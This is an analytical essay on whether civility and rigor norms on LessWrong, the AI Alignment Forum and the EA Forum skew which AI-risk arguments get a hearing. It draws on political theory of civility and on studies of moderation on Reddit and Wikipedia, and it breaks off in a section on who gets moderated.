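# How civility and rigor norms affect which AI risk arguments are heard

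## Where AI risk is argued and the points at which an argument can be stopped

Much of the public argument over whether advanced AI could lead to catastrophe takes place on three web forums: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Members expect each other to follow civility norms, which govern how people treat one another in argument, and rigor norms, which govern how much evidence or precision a claim needs before others accept it or give it attention. Members disagree about whether these norms keep the discussion honest or exclude certain conclusions.

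A small dispute on LessWrong shows how the disagreement arises. In *How to think about enemies*, Gabriel Alfour, who believes that AI could cause human extinction, told readers who favour nuclear power that Greenpeace is their enemy. One reader thought he was probably right but said that anyone who makes people think worse of a real organisation should cite evidence, as a journalist would. Alfour replied that this demand for rigor was selective and created "an extremely strong positivity bias". He did not object to politeness, but he was worried about AI companies, and he blamed the same habit for the help that LessWrong's members had given to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

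### The forums and their public

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about clear reasoning. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now runs it, along with the AI Alignment Forum and a conference campus. LessWrong had about 4.2 million visitors in 2025. The regulars are far fewer and fairly young, with a median age of 29 among the 552 people who answered one census.

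Lightcone's money used to come largely from foundations. Open Philanthropy (2023), in *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, recommended $2.96 million over two years, most of it for LessWrong. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since stopped funding Lightcone, and private donors cover most of its costs. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page showed $1.46 million raised towards a $2 million goal. Lightcone has also begun directing money to others through a platform that matches donors with projects. Its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, put the first round of grants at about $20 million, with a 3% platform fee.

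None of this suggests that Lightcone is friendly to the AI companies. It built the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. That is evidence against the view that LessWrong, which Lightcone runs, protects the companies, though an operator's politics do not determine how thousands of users vote. Funding may also change. Anthropic's founders have made pledges, not legally binding, to give shares worth tens of billions of dollars to charity, and some members already expect the money to bring a bias in the company's favour.

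The AI Alignment Forum is the technical one of the three. According to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*, it opened in October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum. Its founders said their first priority was to avert catastrophe from AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and they wanted a place where established researchers could work and new ones could learn. Because that purpose assumes the danger is real, sceptics start as outsiders there even before anyone enforces a norm.

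The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. The site covers AI risk alongside global health and animal welfare. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which owns it, spent $21.8 million in 2025 and ended the year with 66 staff, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). That document also lists dependence on a single funder among the movement's risks and a better public image among the Centre's goals. Sarah Cheng, the forum's departing head, wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that only about one and a half full-time posts remain there and that Toby Tremlett now leads both the site and its moderators. She also wrote that drama draws the most engagement and produces the worst comment sections, and that she no longer trusts the community to correct itself.

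Employees of AI companies post on these sites beside people who want the companies stopped, and sometimes note where they work. Critics of OpenAI could also apply for funding from its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of who pays for work on AI risk, lists nothing from the foundation in 2025 and an expected $250 million in 2026, compared with $400 million and an expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving.

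The forums matter beyond their membership. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, said that the risks people raised with him in China closely resembled those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He did not know how much of the similarity was due to the forums.

### The range of positions

Four broad positions meet in these discussions, and plenty of people hold a mixture.

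Some think that careful companies can develop advanced AI safely. Anthropic's conduct roughly fits this view, since it builds some of the most capable models and also funds groups that advocate AI safeguards. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that its gifts to one such group, Public First Action, had reached $40 million. Others, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, want development paused or banned. People in the first camp tend to be company-friendly, meaning they find the conduct of the leading companies broadly defensible. People in the second tend to be company-critical, meaning they think that conduct is reckless and want to oppose or stop it. The match is loose, because a person can want a worldwide pause and still think one company behaves much better than its rivals.

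A third group holds that present harms matter more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a moderate case for this in *What Is AI Safety?*. They list biased algorithms, misinformation, breaches of privacy and the concentration of power in private hands, and argue that AI safety researchers often treat work on these problems as marginal to the field or outside it. They propose a single field that covers every harm from AI, with each project judged on its merits. Others in this group go further and treat talk of extinction as a diversion from more immediate harms.

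The last position is the sceptical one, that catastrophic risk from AI is small, distant or badly argued for. Its best-known defender is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. They compared LeCun's reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. The two men agree that extinction is unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects defences to keep pace with attacks, with personal AI assistants working like spam filters. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual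 motion machine.

In the same study, Koçak and colleagues had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions in the podcasts. If that holds for arguments in general, a critic asking for more rigor can nearly always find a gap, on any side, so the effect of rigor norms depends heavily on whom people choose to ask. Pessimistic conclusions came with slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. But that was on a general-interest podcast. On LessWrong, where worry about AI is common, the extra burden may well fall on sceptics.

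It is easier to show that worry is common among the field's leading figures. At a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026, the median respondent gave a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. A commenter on the EA Forum report of the results, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos from that cluster to read, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that the cluster makes up perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. If the commenter is right, a view's popularity at such gatherings is weak evidence of its quality.

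### Five points at which an argument can be stopped

An argument for any of these positions can fail to get a hearing at five points.

1. Nobody voices it. Replying to Tremlett's *What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?* (2026), a user called titotal wrote that many outside experts barely know the effective altruism community exists or reject some of its fundamentals, so whatever objections they have may never appear there.
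2. Moderators refuse to publish it. LessWrong turns away submissions that break its policy on AI-generated text, and a newcomer's sound argument could go out with them.
3. It ranks low. Votes give each post a score, called karma, that affects how many people see it; the reader who wanted sources about Greenpeace said that a post twice as harsh, with its claims substantiated, would not have got the same downvote.
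4. People read it and do not answer. Research on algorithmic bias is easy to find, yet by the account of Harding and Kirk-Giannini many AI safety researchers treat it as somebody else's subject.
5. Its author leaves. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to fiction and Scott Alexander, another leading contributor, moved most of his writing to his own blog; by 2015 activity on LessWrong was a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site's history.

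As far as that history shows, nobody drove Yudkowsky or Alexander out of LessWrong. Their case shows only how much a forum can lose when a few people start writing elsewhere. LessWrong recovered after a relaunch in 2017.

The fourth point is uptake, which means that an audience seriously considers an argument. This is different from permission to speak, though the two are easily confused. A post can stay online for years, break no rule, offend nobody and still get no uptake. Moderators have little power over uptake.

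Some of these points are easier to observe than others. Anyone can look up the karma of a published post. LessWrong displays the submissions it has rejected, and Cheng thinks the EA Forum should do the same. But an argument that nobody made leaves no record, and an author who has gone quiet seldom explains why. A study that counts posts and votes will therefore miss the first point and most of the fifth. It could find that submitted arguments were treated evenly without detecting that others were never submitted.

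Small differences also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that arguments for one position get past each of the five points 90% of the time, and arguments for another 80% of the time. About 59% (0.9⁵) of arguments for the first position would get past all five, compared with about 33% (0.8⁵) for the second. The second position would be heard a little more than half as often as the first, even though the difference at any single point might not look like a problem.

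When an argument is stopped, this can usually be explained without assuming bad motives. The volume of new submissions to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, much of it machine-written, and no audience could read all of it, let alone reply. Some selection is unavoidable, but people dispute whether it favors better arguments.

### Unequal effect and biased application

If a count showed that posts critical of companies fail more often than posts favorable to them, the reason could be an unequal effect of the rule or biased application of it. A rule has an unequal effect when it stops one side's arguments more often than the other's, whatever the reason. It is applied with bias when the people who enforce it treat equal cases differently because of the conclusion or the speaker.

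The rule that Alfour's reader proposed would almost certainly have an unequal effect. It requires sources from anyone whose post makes people think worse of a real organisation, but nothing extra for praise. Critics of OpenAI write such posts all the time, while its defenders need to only when they criticise a rival or a campaign group. Alfour therefore seems right that even a scrupulously fair moderator would stop more criticism of the company than praise of it. Whether that is a fault depends on how the harm of false accusations compares with the harm of false reassurance. His reader thought that groups arguing about politics almost always hold attacks on their opponents to too low a standard, and that a community's criticism does more good when its standards are strict.

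Moderators would be applying the norms with bias if they left up an unsourced attack on Greenpeace but took down an equally unsourced attack on Anthropic. Voters might also be biased against Anthropic, accepting a poorly supported accusation because they dislike the company or discounting a good argument because its author works there. They might expect a sceptic to answer fifteen years of earlier posts but accept a forecast of doom on its author's word. Showing any of these biases requires pairs of cases that differ only in the target or the speaker. Totals are not enough, because opposite biases can cancel out.

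Some cases do suggest even-handedness, if only in small matters. LessWrong usually keeps organisational announcements off its front page, and it applied that rule to the announcement of *Lightcone Commons*, a project of the site's own operator, placing it in the less prominent "personal blog" section.

One side's arguments may also simply be worse. If company-critical posts more often lack sources, or sceptical posts more often ignore existing replies, a good rule applied fairly will stop more of them. Disagreement can have the same effect if voters mark down posts because they think them false, not because of any norm about tone or evidence. The question is whether the civility and rigor norms stop some positions more often than the merits of their arguments explain. The answer could well differ between the two norms, and the position at a disadvantage may differ between LessWrong and the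 EA Forum.

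## What civility asks, and the case that it excludes people

Political theorists were debating whether civility silences people long before the question came up in online discussions of AI. Their examples come mostly from slavery, segregation and the struggle for women's rights, where the powerful often responded to a complaint by objecting to how it was made. The claim that politeness on LessWrong protects AI companies is a version of the same argument, which is much stronger against some kinds of civility than others.

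### Four meanings of civility

In everyday use, civility means politeness, such as not insulting, sneering at or shouting down other people. *Incivility as Dissent* (Edyvane 2020) distinguishes this from political civility, which concerns what people owe each other as citizens. A person can be polite without being a good citizen, or the reverse.

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "duty of civility" in the political sense. The duty concerns the reasons people give for laws, not their tone. He argued that because citizens hold different religions and moral philosophies, anyone who wants to impose a law on the rest should defend it with principles that the rest could also accept. Rawls later relaxed this, as Christopher Zurn notes in *Political Civility* (2013), so that people may start from their own religious or moral doctrine if they supply shared reasons in due course.

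Teresa Bejan, another political theorist, defends a less demanding standard in her book *Mere Civility*. J.P. Messina's *Ethics in Conversation* (2022) describes the three traditions she compares. Thomas Hobbes wanted people to keep contentious opinions to themselves for the sake of peace. John Locke wanted them to argue, but gently and out of concern for the other person's good. Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, asked only that people follow local customs of respectful behaviour and keep talking to those they disagree with. They could say openly that they found the other side's beliefs contemptible. Bejan agrees with Williams and calls his standard "mere civility".

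The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun defines civility as the display of respect, tolerance and considerateness. People can communicate these attitudes only through conventions that others recognise, so civility always depends on some society's rules of behaviour. It also differs from treating people well. In one of Calhoun's examples, an employer follows every rule on fair hiring and then tells a new employee that he got the job only because he is black. The employer has treated him fairly but uncivilly. A thief whose victims never find out has wronged them without displaying any disrespect.

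A comment can be civil in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a LessWrong member compares an AI company's safety commitments with its latest release and writes: "I am sorry to say this to the people here who work there, several of whom I like. I think your leaders knowingly broke their promise and are endangering everyone alive. You should resign, and the government should shut the company down."

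The post is polite. It also meets Bejan's standard of mere civility if the author follows the site's customs and stays to read the replies. An author who refused to hear from any employee after posting it would fail that standard, even without writing anything rude.

Rawls's duty applies only to the demand for a shutdown, because only that part calls for state coercion. The demand meets the duty if the author justifies it by public safety, which nearly any citizen accepts as a reason for a law. It would not meet the duty if the author's only reason were that God forbids people to make minds, even in softer wording.

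Calhoun's standard is the hardest to apply. Accusing someone of breaking a promise treats them as responsible for their acts, which is a form of respect. The sociologist Orlando Patterson, whom Edyvane quotes, made this point about slavery, arguing that a master who screams "thief" at a slave has admitted that the slave is a moral being. But if the forum's members understand any claim about bad faith as a sign of contempt, using the word "knowingly" displays disrespect whatever the author meant. Two moderators who cared about respect could reasonably disagree about the post.

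On the AI forums, civility norms cover tone, charity and personal accusation, so they combine politeness with parts of Locke's and Calhoun's standards. A forum could keep some of these norms and drop others. For example, a rule against insults would allow the invented post, but a rule against alleging bad faith would probably prohibit it.

### The exclusion argument

Critics of civility seldom set out their case in steps, but most versions rely on three claims and a conclusion.

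1. The norms reflect the habits of people who already get a hearing.
2. Complying with them costs people with a grievance more than it costs others.
3. When someone breaks them, listeners use the breach as an excuse to ignore the content.
4. The norms therefore protect existing power, whether or not anyone intends it.

*Legitimizing Public Discourse* (2002), a conference paper co-written by the rhetoric scholar Raymie McKerrow, puts the objection briefly: everyone is welcome at the table and may speak if what they say is civil, but the people already seated decide what "civil" means.

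Zurn gives an example of this from 1828, when the feminist Fannie Wright lectured in public. One newspaper wrote that she had ceased to be a woman and become "a female monster". That editor would have considered her uncivil whatever words she chose, because the code did not allow women to give public lectures at all. Edyvane draws on the sociologist Norbert Elias to explain how such codes last. Elias traced European manners over centuries and argued that Europeans forgot this history and took their manners for a sign of natural superiority.

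The political scientist Lynn Sanders extended the charge from manners to reasoned discussion. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), she argued that calls to deliberate tend to favour people who already sound calm and reasonable. Part of her evidence came from juries, whose members are supposed to be equals. *Democratic Theory and Political Science* cites her for the finding that jury deliberations often reflect gender and social biases. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their experience in their own way without having to show that it serves a common purpose. Scudder (2015) groups her with the political theorist Iris Marion Young because both hold that a discussion which admits only rational argument favours people in power, including white men, over people who rely on emotional speech or rhetoric.

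Young developed the claim about the burdens of taking part in "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy" (2001; published in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa*, 2014), written largely as a dialogue between an activist and a believer in democracy by discussion. The activist points out that even an open hearing is hard for some people to attend, because they have to learn that it is happening, get time off work, find childcare and understand the procedure. When Oregon consulted the public on its health programme for people with low incomes, the participants were mostly white, middle-class and healthy.

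Anger can also hurt the people who express it. In 1965 the writer James Baldwin debated the conservative editor William F. Buckley at the Cambridge Union on whether the American dream had come at the expense of black Americans. Buckley conceded that the situation was "dastardly" but warned that black anger would only hurt black people. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Amia Srinivasan (2018) replies that we can ask whether anger fits the facts as well as whether it helps. Suppose an unfaithful lover tells you not to get angry because it will only make him cheat more. He may be right, but that doesn't show that your anger is unjustified.

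Srinivasan argues that anger is apt only if it is about a real moral violation. The angry person must also know of the violation, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. She compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty, which has a value beyond knowing that something is beautiful. People whose apt anger would make their situation worse must therefore either forgo that anger, and lose its value, or accept the harm. Srinivasan calls having to make this choice "affective injustice", a wrong added to the original one.

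Srinivasan holds that anger is a form of communication, a call for others to share one's judgement of what happened. If so, a calm post may state an accusation accurately and still leave out that call. That would be a problem for a defender of civility who says people can feel as angry as they like if they write calmly, a reply Srinivasan also considers.

Edyvane describes a familiar cycle in which people without power are ignored, start to shout, and are then told to calm down if they want to be taken seriously. He quotes the political theorist Linda Zerilli, who writes that women and African Americans faced charges of incivility in American history "just by virtue of daring to show up in public". She argues that the charge was a way to mask and manage their demands for inclusion. Young says that the word "extremist" similarly lets people dismiss any challenge to basic institutions without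 examining it. People can also use one person's incivility to dismiss a whole cause. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison really was abusive to his opponents, and by Zurn's account they used this to exclude the whole subject of abolition from civilised discussion.

Young's activist also objects that a discussion can be courteous and still leave the main question off the agenda. In one example, a county welfare department invites an anti-poverty group to join an advisory council. The group declines because the council may decide where to put the offices but not how much money there is or who qualifies for help. Young thinks many advocates of deliberation have no satisfactory answer to this objection, though she does not side with the activist overall and says democracy needs both activism and deliberation. Emily Robertson (2001), in *Why Can't We Have It All?*, accepts the point as a useful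 addition to deliberative theory, which she says should include ways of exposing inequalities that persist even when discussion is genuinely inclusive.

### Greensboro

The best-known historical case comes from William Chafe's *Civilities and Civil Rights* (1980), a history of Greensboro, North Carolina. The city's white leaders were proud of their moderation. In May 1954, the day after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, the school board voted six to one to look for ways to comply. Three years later it admitted six black pupils to white schools. The city did not fully desegregate its schools until 1971, later than many other southern cities.

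Chafe blamed a local idea of civility that combined personal courtesy with a horror of open conflict. White leaders would receive black petitioners, listen to them and ask for patience. Petitioners who then pressed harder were breaking the rules, while those who didn't confirmed the leaders' belief that race relations were good.

On 1 February 1960, four students from the city's black college sat down at the lunch counter in Woolworth's, asked for coffee and stayed when the staff refused to serve them. Hundreds of others soon joined the protest. The students agreed to stop while a committee looked for a settlement, but they resumed the protest when the stores still refused to serve black customers at their counters. Woolworth's began serving them that July, after months of lost business.

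This fits the exclusion argument well. White leaders set the code, keeping to it hurt black residents, and a breach gave the leaders a reason to talk about order and timing instead of segregation. But the students were scrupulously polite. Many white residents found them uncivil because they had forced the conflict into the open and would not let it drop. Greensboro is therefore strong evidence against civility in Hobbes's sense, where people keep quiet about whatever divides them, but weak evidence against a rule that forbids insults.

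### Incivility as a form of dissent

If the exclusion argument is right, some rudeness is worth reconsidering. Edyvane argues that rudeness can be a form of political dissent, distinct from what he calls anti-sociality. A dissenter accepts the authority of the code of manners and breaks it deliberately, while an anti-social person does not notice the code or does not feel bound by it. One of Edyvane's dissenters is Colin Kaepernick, the American football player who knelt during the national anthem to protest police brutality. Kneeling had meaning only because Kaepernick and his audience shared an understanding of what standing for the anthem expresses.

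Dissent of this kind can work. President Trump called for teams to fire players who knelt, and the row that followed gave Kaepernick the national conversation about race he had wanted. Edyvane thinks such dissent can express solidarity or preserve the dissenter's self-respect even when it changes nothing. But he expects its practical value to be limited unless the act is very prominent or thousands of people do the same. He also admits that the motives behind rude behaviour are usually hard to read. A moderator with only a few paragraphs to go on would therefore have trouble telling a dissenter from a troll.

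### Objections to each claim

Calhoun would grant that the norms come from some group's habits. People need a shared code to show respect, every code has a history, and a bad history does not prove that a rule does harm now. Zurn adds that people disadvantaged by a convention have often managed to change it. Opponents of Gandhi and Martin Luther King attacked nonviolent disobedience as uncivil, but most people now accept it as civil. He concedes that later reform may be little help to someone the norms exclude today.

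Bejan's solution is a less demanding standard, "mere civility", which allows open scorn for other people's opinions and so takes little social polish for a newcomer to meet. Messina points out a difficulty that he does not try to resolve. Mere civility means following local customs, and these can require a gentle tone. They can also exclude people, as segregated lunch counters did. On a forum with strict customs, mere civility would therefore be strict.

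Critics probably overstate how much the aggrieved must give up to be civil. Zurn insists that civility does not require compromise, consensus or a pleasant mood. A person can refuse to concede anything, make the audience very uncomfortable and still be civil. Srinivasan's argument also has a limit. In the blog post *Haters gonna hate*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2019) finds her otherwise persuasive but objects that judging whether anger is apt first requires a theory of what is morally wrong that does not rest on the anger itself.

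Incivility also harms the weak. Zurn cites research on politeness in which people held the less powerful to higher standards and more readily excused aggression from the powerful. This supports the critics' suspicion that people enforce civility with bias. It also suggests that the strong would gain most if the norms disappeared, since they already get away with more. Trump's reply to Kaepernick, for example, was much ruder than Kaepernick's kneeling. Edyvane himself discusses a member of an elite Oxford dining club who burns a £50 note in front of a homeless man, which is a case of the strong using incivility against the weak. Norms of civility can give timid or unpopular speakers some protection from people like this, but only research on real forums can show who leaves when a discussion turns nasty.

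The claim about listeners is harder to answer. Zurn counts real listening as part of civility, so a reader who dismisses an argument because its author was rude has broken the norm too, and the fault is the reader's rather than the norm's. Messina, who thinks mere civility is not enough, wants people to assume good faith and reply to the argument in front of them. But he also wants them to apply this standard to themselves instead of policing others, because he accepts that the powerful have used civility as a weapon. His advice is sensible for forum members but less useful to moderators, whose job is to police others.

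Readers also can't simply decide to ignore tone. Edyvane reports that in political scientist Diana Mutz's research on uncivil television arguments, viewers found opinions less legitimate when they saw someone express them rudely and in close-up. Viewers also paid more attention to rude opinions and were more likely to remember them and pass them on. An angry critic may therefore gain an audience while losing credibility.

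The exclusion argument concludes that civility protects existing power. Edyvane warns against imagining a "civility conspiracy", since people who call someone rude generally do so because they find that person rude. The argument can hold without a conspiracy, because an unequal effect is enough. But it does require that the people with the grievance be the people without power, and it is little help in cases where both sides have some.

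Robert Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends democratic discussion against Young's activist and challenges activism in turn. Archon Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, seeks a middle course, adapting principles from the ethics of civil disobedience. He argues that people who believe in deliberation should tolerate a fair amount of imperfection in it. They should assume that others are willing to argue in good faith until shown otherwise, and should try persuasion first. If persuasion fails, they may apply pressure in proportion to the other side's refusal. When disadvantaged people miss a meeting because they lack time or money, the right response is to help them take part. When officials claim to deliberate but refuse to consider certain options, publicity or demonstrations may be justified.

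### Does the argument apply to a research forum?

Young was writing about decisions that become law and bind even the people left out of the discussion. Discussions on LessWrong and the EA Forum don't produce laws, nobody has to join, and a member who leaves can publish elsewhere the same day. People excluded from a forum do lose the attention of its readers, some of whom work at AI companies or fund research, but this is a much smaller harm than exclusion from politics.

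The claim about habits mostly fails for members who are critical of the companies. LessWrong's founder is one of them, and many others are educated insiders who have written in the site's style for years, so they are already part of the discussion. The claim is more plausible for people who come from elsewhere, such as a campaigner used to speaking at rallies, or a researcher on algorithmic bias who finds the forums' detached tone evasive. It could also hold for a sceptic who knows the machine learning literature well but not the forums' vocabulary. If the forums' manners exclude anyone, it is probably people like these, who do not all hold the same view of the companies.

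Civility norms burden some people more than others on a forum, as they did in Greensboro, but for a different reason. In Greensboro the burden depended on a person's place in society. On a forum it depends more on how serious a wrong the person believes they are describing. A strict rule about tone requires more restraint from someone who thinks a company is gambling with her children's lives than from someone who finds its conduct defensible. But an employee whom strangers accuse of helping to kill everyone also has to hold back, as does a sceptic who believes the forums are terrifying young people for no good reason.

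Srinivasan's test for apt anger cannot decide between them, because it requires a real moral violation and the members disagree about whether the companies are committing one. Her paper also largely sets aside the anger of uninvolved third parties, but everyone is involved if the companies' harshest critics are right. If the sceptics are right, much of the anger is inapt, however sincere.

The claim that listeners can use an author's tone as an excuse to skip the argument holds up best, because it does not depend on social class or on who is right. Votes make this worse, since a reader who dislikes the tone can downvote the post for everyone else. This could happen to a furious critic of OpenAI or to a sneering sceptic. Readers would be applying the civility norm with bias if they forgave the same tone in posts they agreed with.

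Another objection is that civility norms favor the powerful. The most powerful party in these disputes is the AI company, which is usually the subject of the conversation and not a participant, and which has other ways to be heard. Young's activist compares street protest to David facing the Goliath of state and corporate power, and an angry forum post has even less power than a protest. But the forum's civility norms strengthen the company only if members extend to it the courtesies they owe each other. Much of the criticism in dispute is hostile without being rude, so a simple rule of politeness would not stop it.

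The company could gain real protection from norms about charity and personal accusation. Charity means presuming good faith, and a company's good faith is often what is in dispute. Zurn, who thinks that civility rules out most personal attacks, makes an exception for the character of candidates for office. A similar exception seems reasonable for executives whose decisions could affect everyone. A forum that bans abuse between members does little to shield the company if it still lets them argue, with evidence, that a chief executive lied. If it treats that argument as uncivil, it shields the company quite a lot.

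Fung's principles similarly imply that if a company will not answer careful questions, its critics may fairly turn to publicity or protest. The critics still may not abuse an employee who comes to the comments to answer.

Young's complaint about agendas sometimes applies. People who politely discuss how a company should test its next model are assuming that there will be one. But LessWrong members who want development halted can and do start discussions about halting it. The forum's founders, moderators and high-karma users hold power there, and some of the most prominent are strongly critical of the companies. Civility norms that protect insiders could therefore work against the companies' defenders, or against sceptics, as easily as against the companies' critics.

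## What studies of online moderation have found

Researchers have tested whether rules bring people into a discussion or push them out, mostly on Wikipedia and Reddit. Reddit consists of thousands of separate forums, called subreddits, run largely by volunteer moderators. The effect of rules depends heavily on what the moderators do. Telling newcomers the rules seems to attract them, while undoing their work without explanation seems to drive them away.

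### Rules that bring people in

The clearest experiment took place in 2016 on r/science, a subreddit about new research with 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. In the month before the experiment, moderators removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. Some people worried that displaying the rules would put newcomers off altogether. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias 2016) describes how Matias and the moderators tested this.

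For 29 days, a subreddit's moderators pinned a notice to the top of randomly chosen discussions. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reports that the notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic. It therefore combined a civility norm with norms about quality. The moderators altered the subreddit's code so that they could not see which discussions had the notice, which kept it from influencing what they removed.

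Across 2,190 discussions, the notice increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70% on average. It also raised the chance that such a comment would follow the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%. These figures imply that for every 100 newcomer comments posted without the notice, the number that stayed up would rise from about 52 to 103 with it, and the number removed from about 48 to 66. Matias accepts that removals may have increased.

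Matias could observe only people who commented, so he could not tell whether the notice changed anyone's behaviour or attracted better-behaved people. He also counted all removals together, so his results do not isolate the effect of the line about abuse. The experiment shows that displaying strict rules helps, but because the same rules applied in every discussion, it did not compare strict rules with lenient ones.

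Reminders can also change how existing members behave. *Behavior toward newcomers and contributions to online communities* examines a website for sharing shopping deals that began reminding members to be considerate of newcomers. Newcomers' deals then received 54% more comments, in a warmer tone, and newcomers were 10% more likely to post again. The researchers detected no improvement in the quality of newcomers' later posts.

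For a more recent paper, *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private subreddits to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Members of two of the groups received reminders to stay civil and respectful, which had no detectable effect on how evenly people took part or how toxic their comments were. But comments were mild in all six groups, averaging 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, so there was little to improve. Two groups are also very few for judging a treatment, and this one consisted mostly of reminders. The researchers think removing or penalising toxic comments might have worked better.

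Oswald and colleagues also found that people who thought the discussion toxic or disrespectful were more likely to write nothing. Among people who wrote at least once, however, those who thought it toxic wrote more. The researchers conclude that a hostile forum may select for members who do not mind hostility much. These are correlations, and people in the same group often disagreed about how toxic the discussion was. Still, if the pattern is general, asking a forum's active members is a poor way to find out whether its tone keeps others away.

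Wikipedia offers much larger numbers. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, collected 57 million comments that editors had left on one another's personal discussion pages, in six languages, and used software to identify the toxic ones. For each editor who received a toxic comment, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before and the 100 days after. They then subtracted the change among similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment:

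lost days = (before − after, toxic comment) − (before − after, ordinary comment)

The loss was 1.2 days on the English Wikipedia, and ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian to 1.9 on the French. These small averages combine editors who carried on as usual with editors who stopped. At every stage of an editor's career, the risk of leaving for good was higher after a toxic comment. Newcomers were already the most likely to leave. On the English Wikipedia, 47% of editors left after their first contribution, compared with 0.7% after their hundredth. In a simulation, about 200 of 1,000 newcomers became long-term editors under ordinary conditions, but almost none did if people left at the rate seen after toxic comments. The second scenario in effect assumes that every edit attracts abuse.

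Because the study did not assign toxic comments at random, something else may explain some of the loss of activity. Smirnov and colleagues point out that these comments are often a reaction to an edit, so the recipient may also have just lost an argument or had their work undone. The study also used software that looks for abusive language, so it supports a rule against abuse but has little bearing on a rule against alleging bad faith.

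### Quality control that drives people away

Wikipedia also shows what can happen when a community enforces quality standards quickly and impersonally. The number of active editors on the English edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. To test whether later newcomers were simply worse, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, had people judge samples of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. The judges saw each newcomer's first edits but not the dates.

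The share of newcomers who were trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 and then stayed fairly steady, but these well-meaning newcomers kept getting a worse reception. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share who had an edit reverted (completely undone by someone else) in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

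Halfaker and colleagues then estimated how rejection affected 1,708 well-meaning newcomers. Those whose work was reverted had about 40% lower odds of staying, and those whose work was deleted had about 55% lower odds. Reverts made with semi-automatic tools seemed to lower the odds much more, though that estimate is very imprecise. But a rough calculation suggests that the increase in reverts directly explains only one to three points of the 14-point fall in survival. The estimates also show a decline in survival unrelated to rejection. The study makes a good case that rejection drives away some promising newcomers, but a weaker case that it caused most of Wikipedia's decline.

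How an edit is rejected may matter as much as the decision to reject it. The judges had the impression that most of the rejected newcomers had misunderstood the community's norms. By custom, an editor whose change is reverted can open a discussion about it, and the editor who reverted it should reply. In 2010, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time, while users of Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied 7% of the time on average. Newcomers who got a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying, although those who stay longer also have more time to receive one.

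Wikipedia's rules became harder to change as well. The community accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 it received only 16 proposals. Editors were more likely to undo a change to an existing policy if a newer member had made it. This is a problem for Zurn's reply to the critics of civility, that people disadvantaged by a convention have often managed to reform it. Reform may be harder for them once a community has written its conventions down and put long-standing members in charge of interpreting them.

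A forum that receives many machine-written submissions, as LessWrong now does, has reasons similar to Wikipedia's for rejecting submissions quickly. Even a rejection that is correct by the forum's standards may drive away someone who would have learned to meet them. *Who, Why, and How*, which covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, criticises earlier research for treating moderation as a single kind of event. It distinguishes events by who moderates, what the violation is and how the moderator words the message. The gap between 56% and 7% on Wikipedia suggests these distinctions are worth making.

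### Who gets moderated

For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed users about posts and accounts that platforms had removed for reasons the users disagreed with. In a sample of 909, political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than other groups. The researchers then analysed 207 responses in detail to see what each group had lost.

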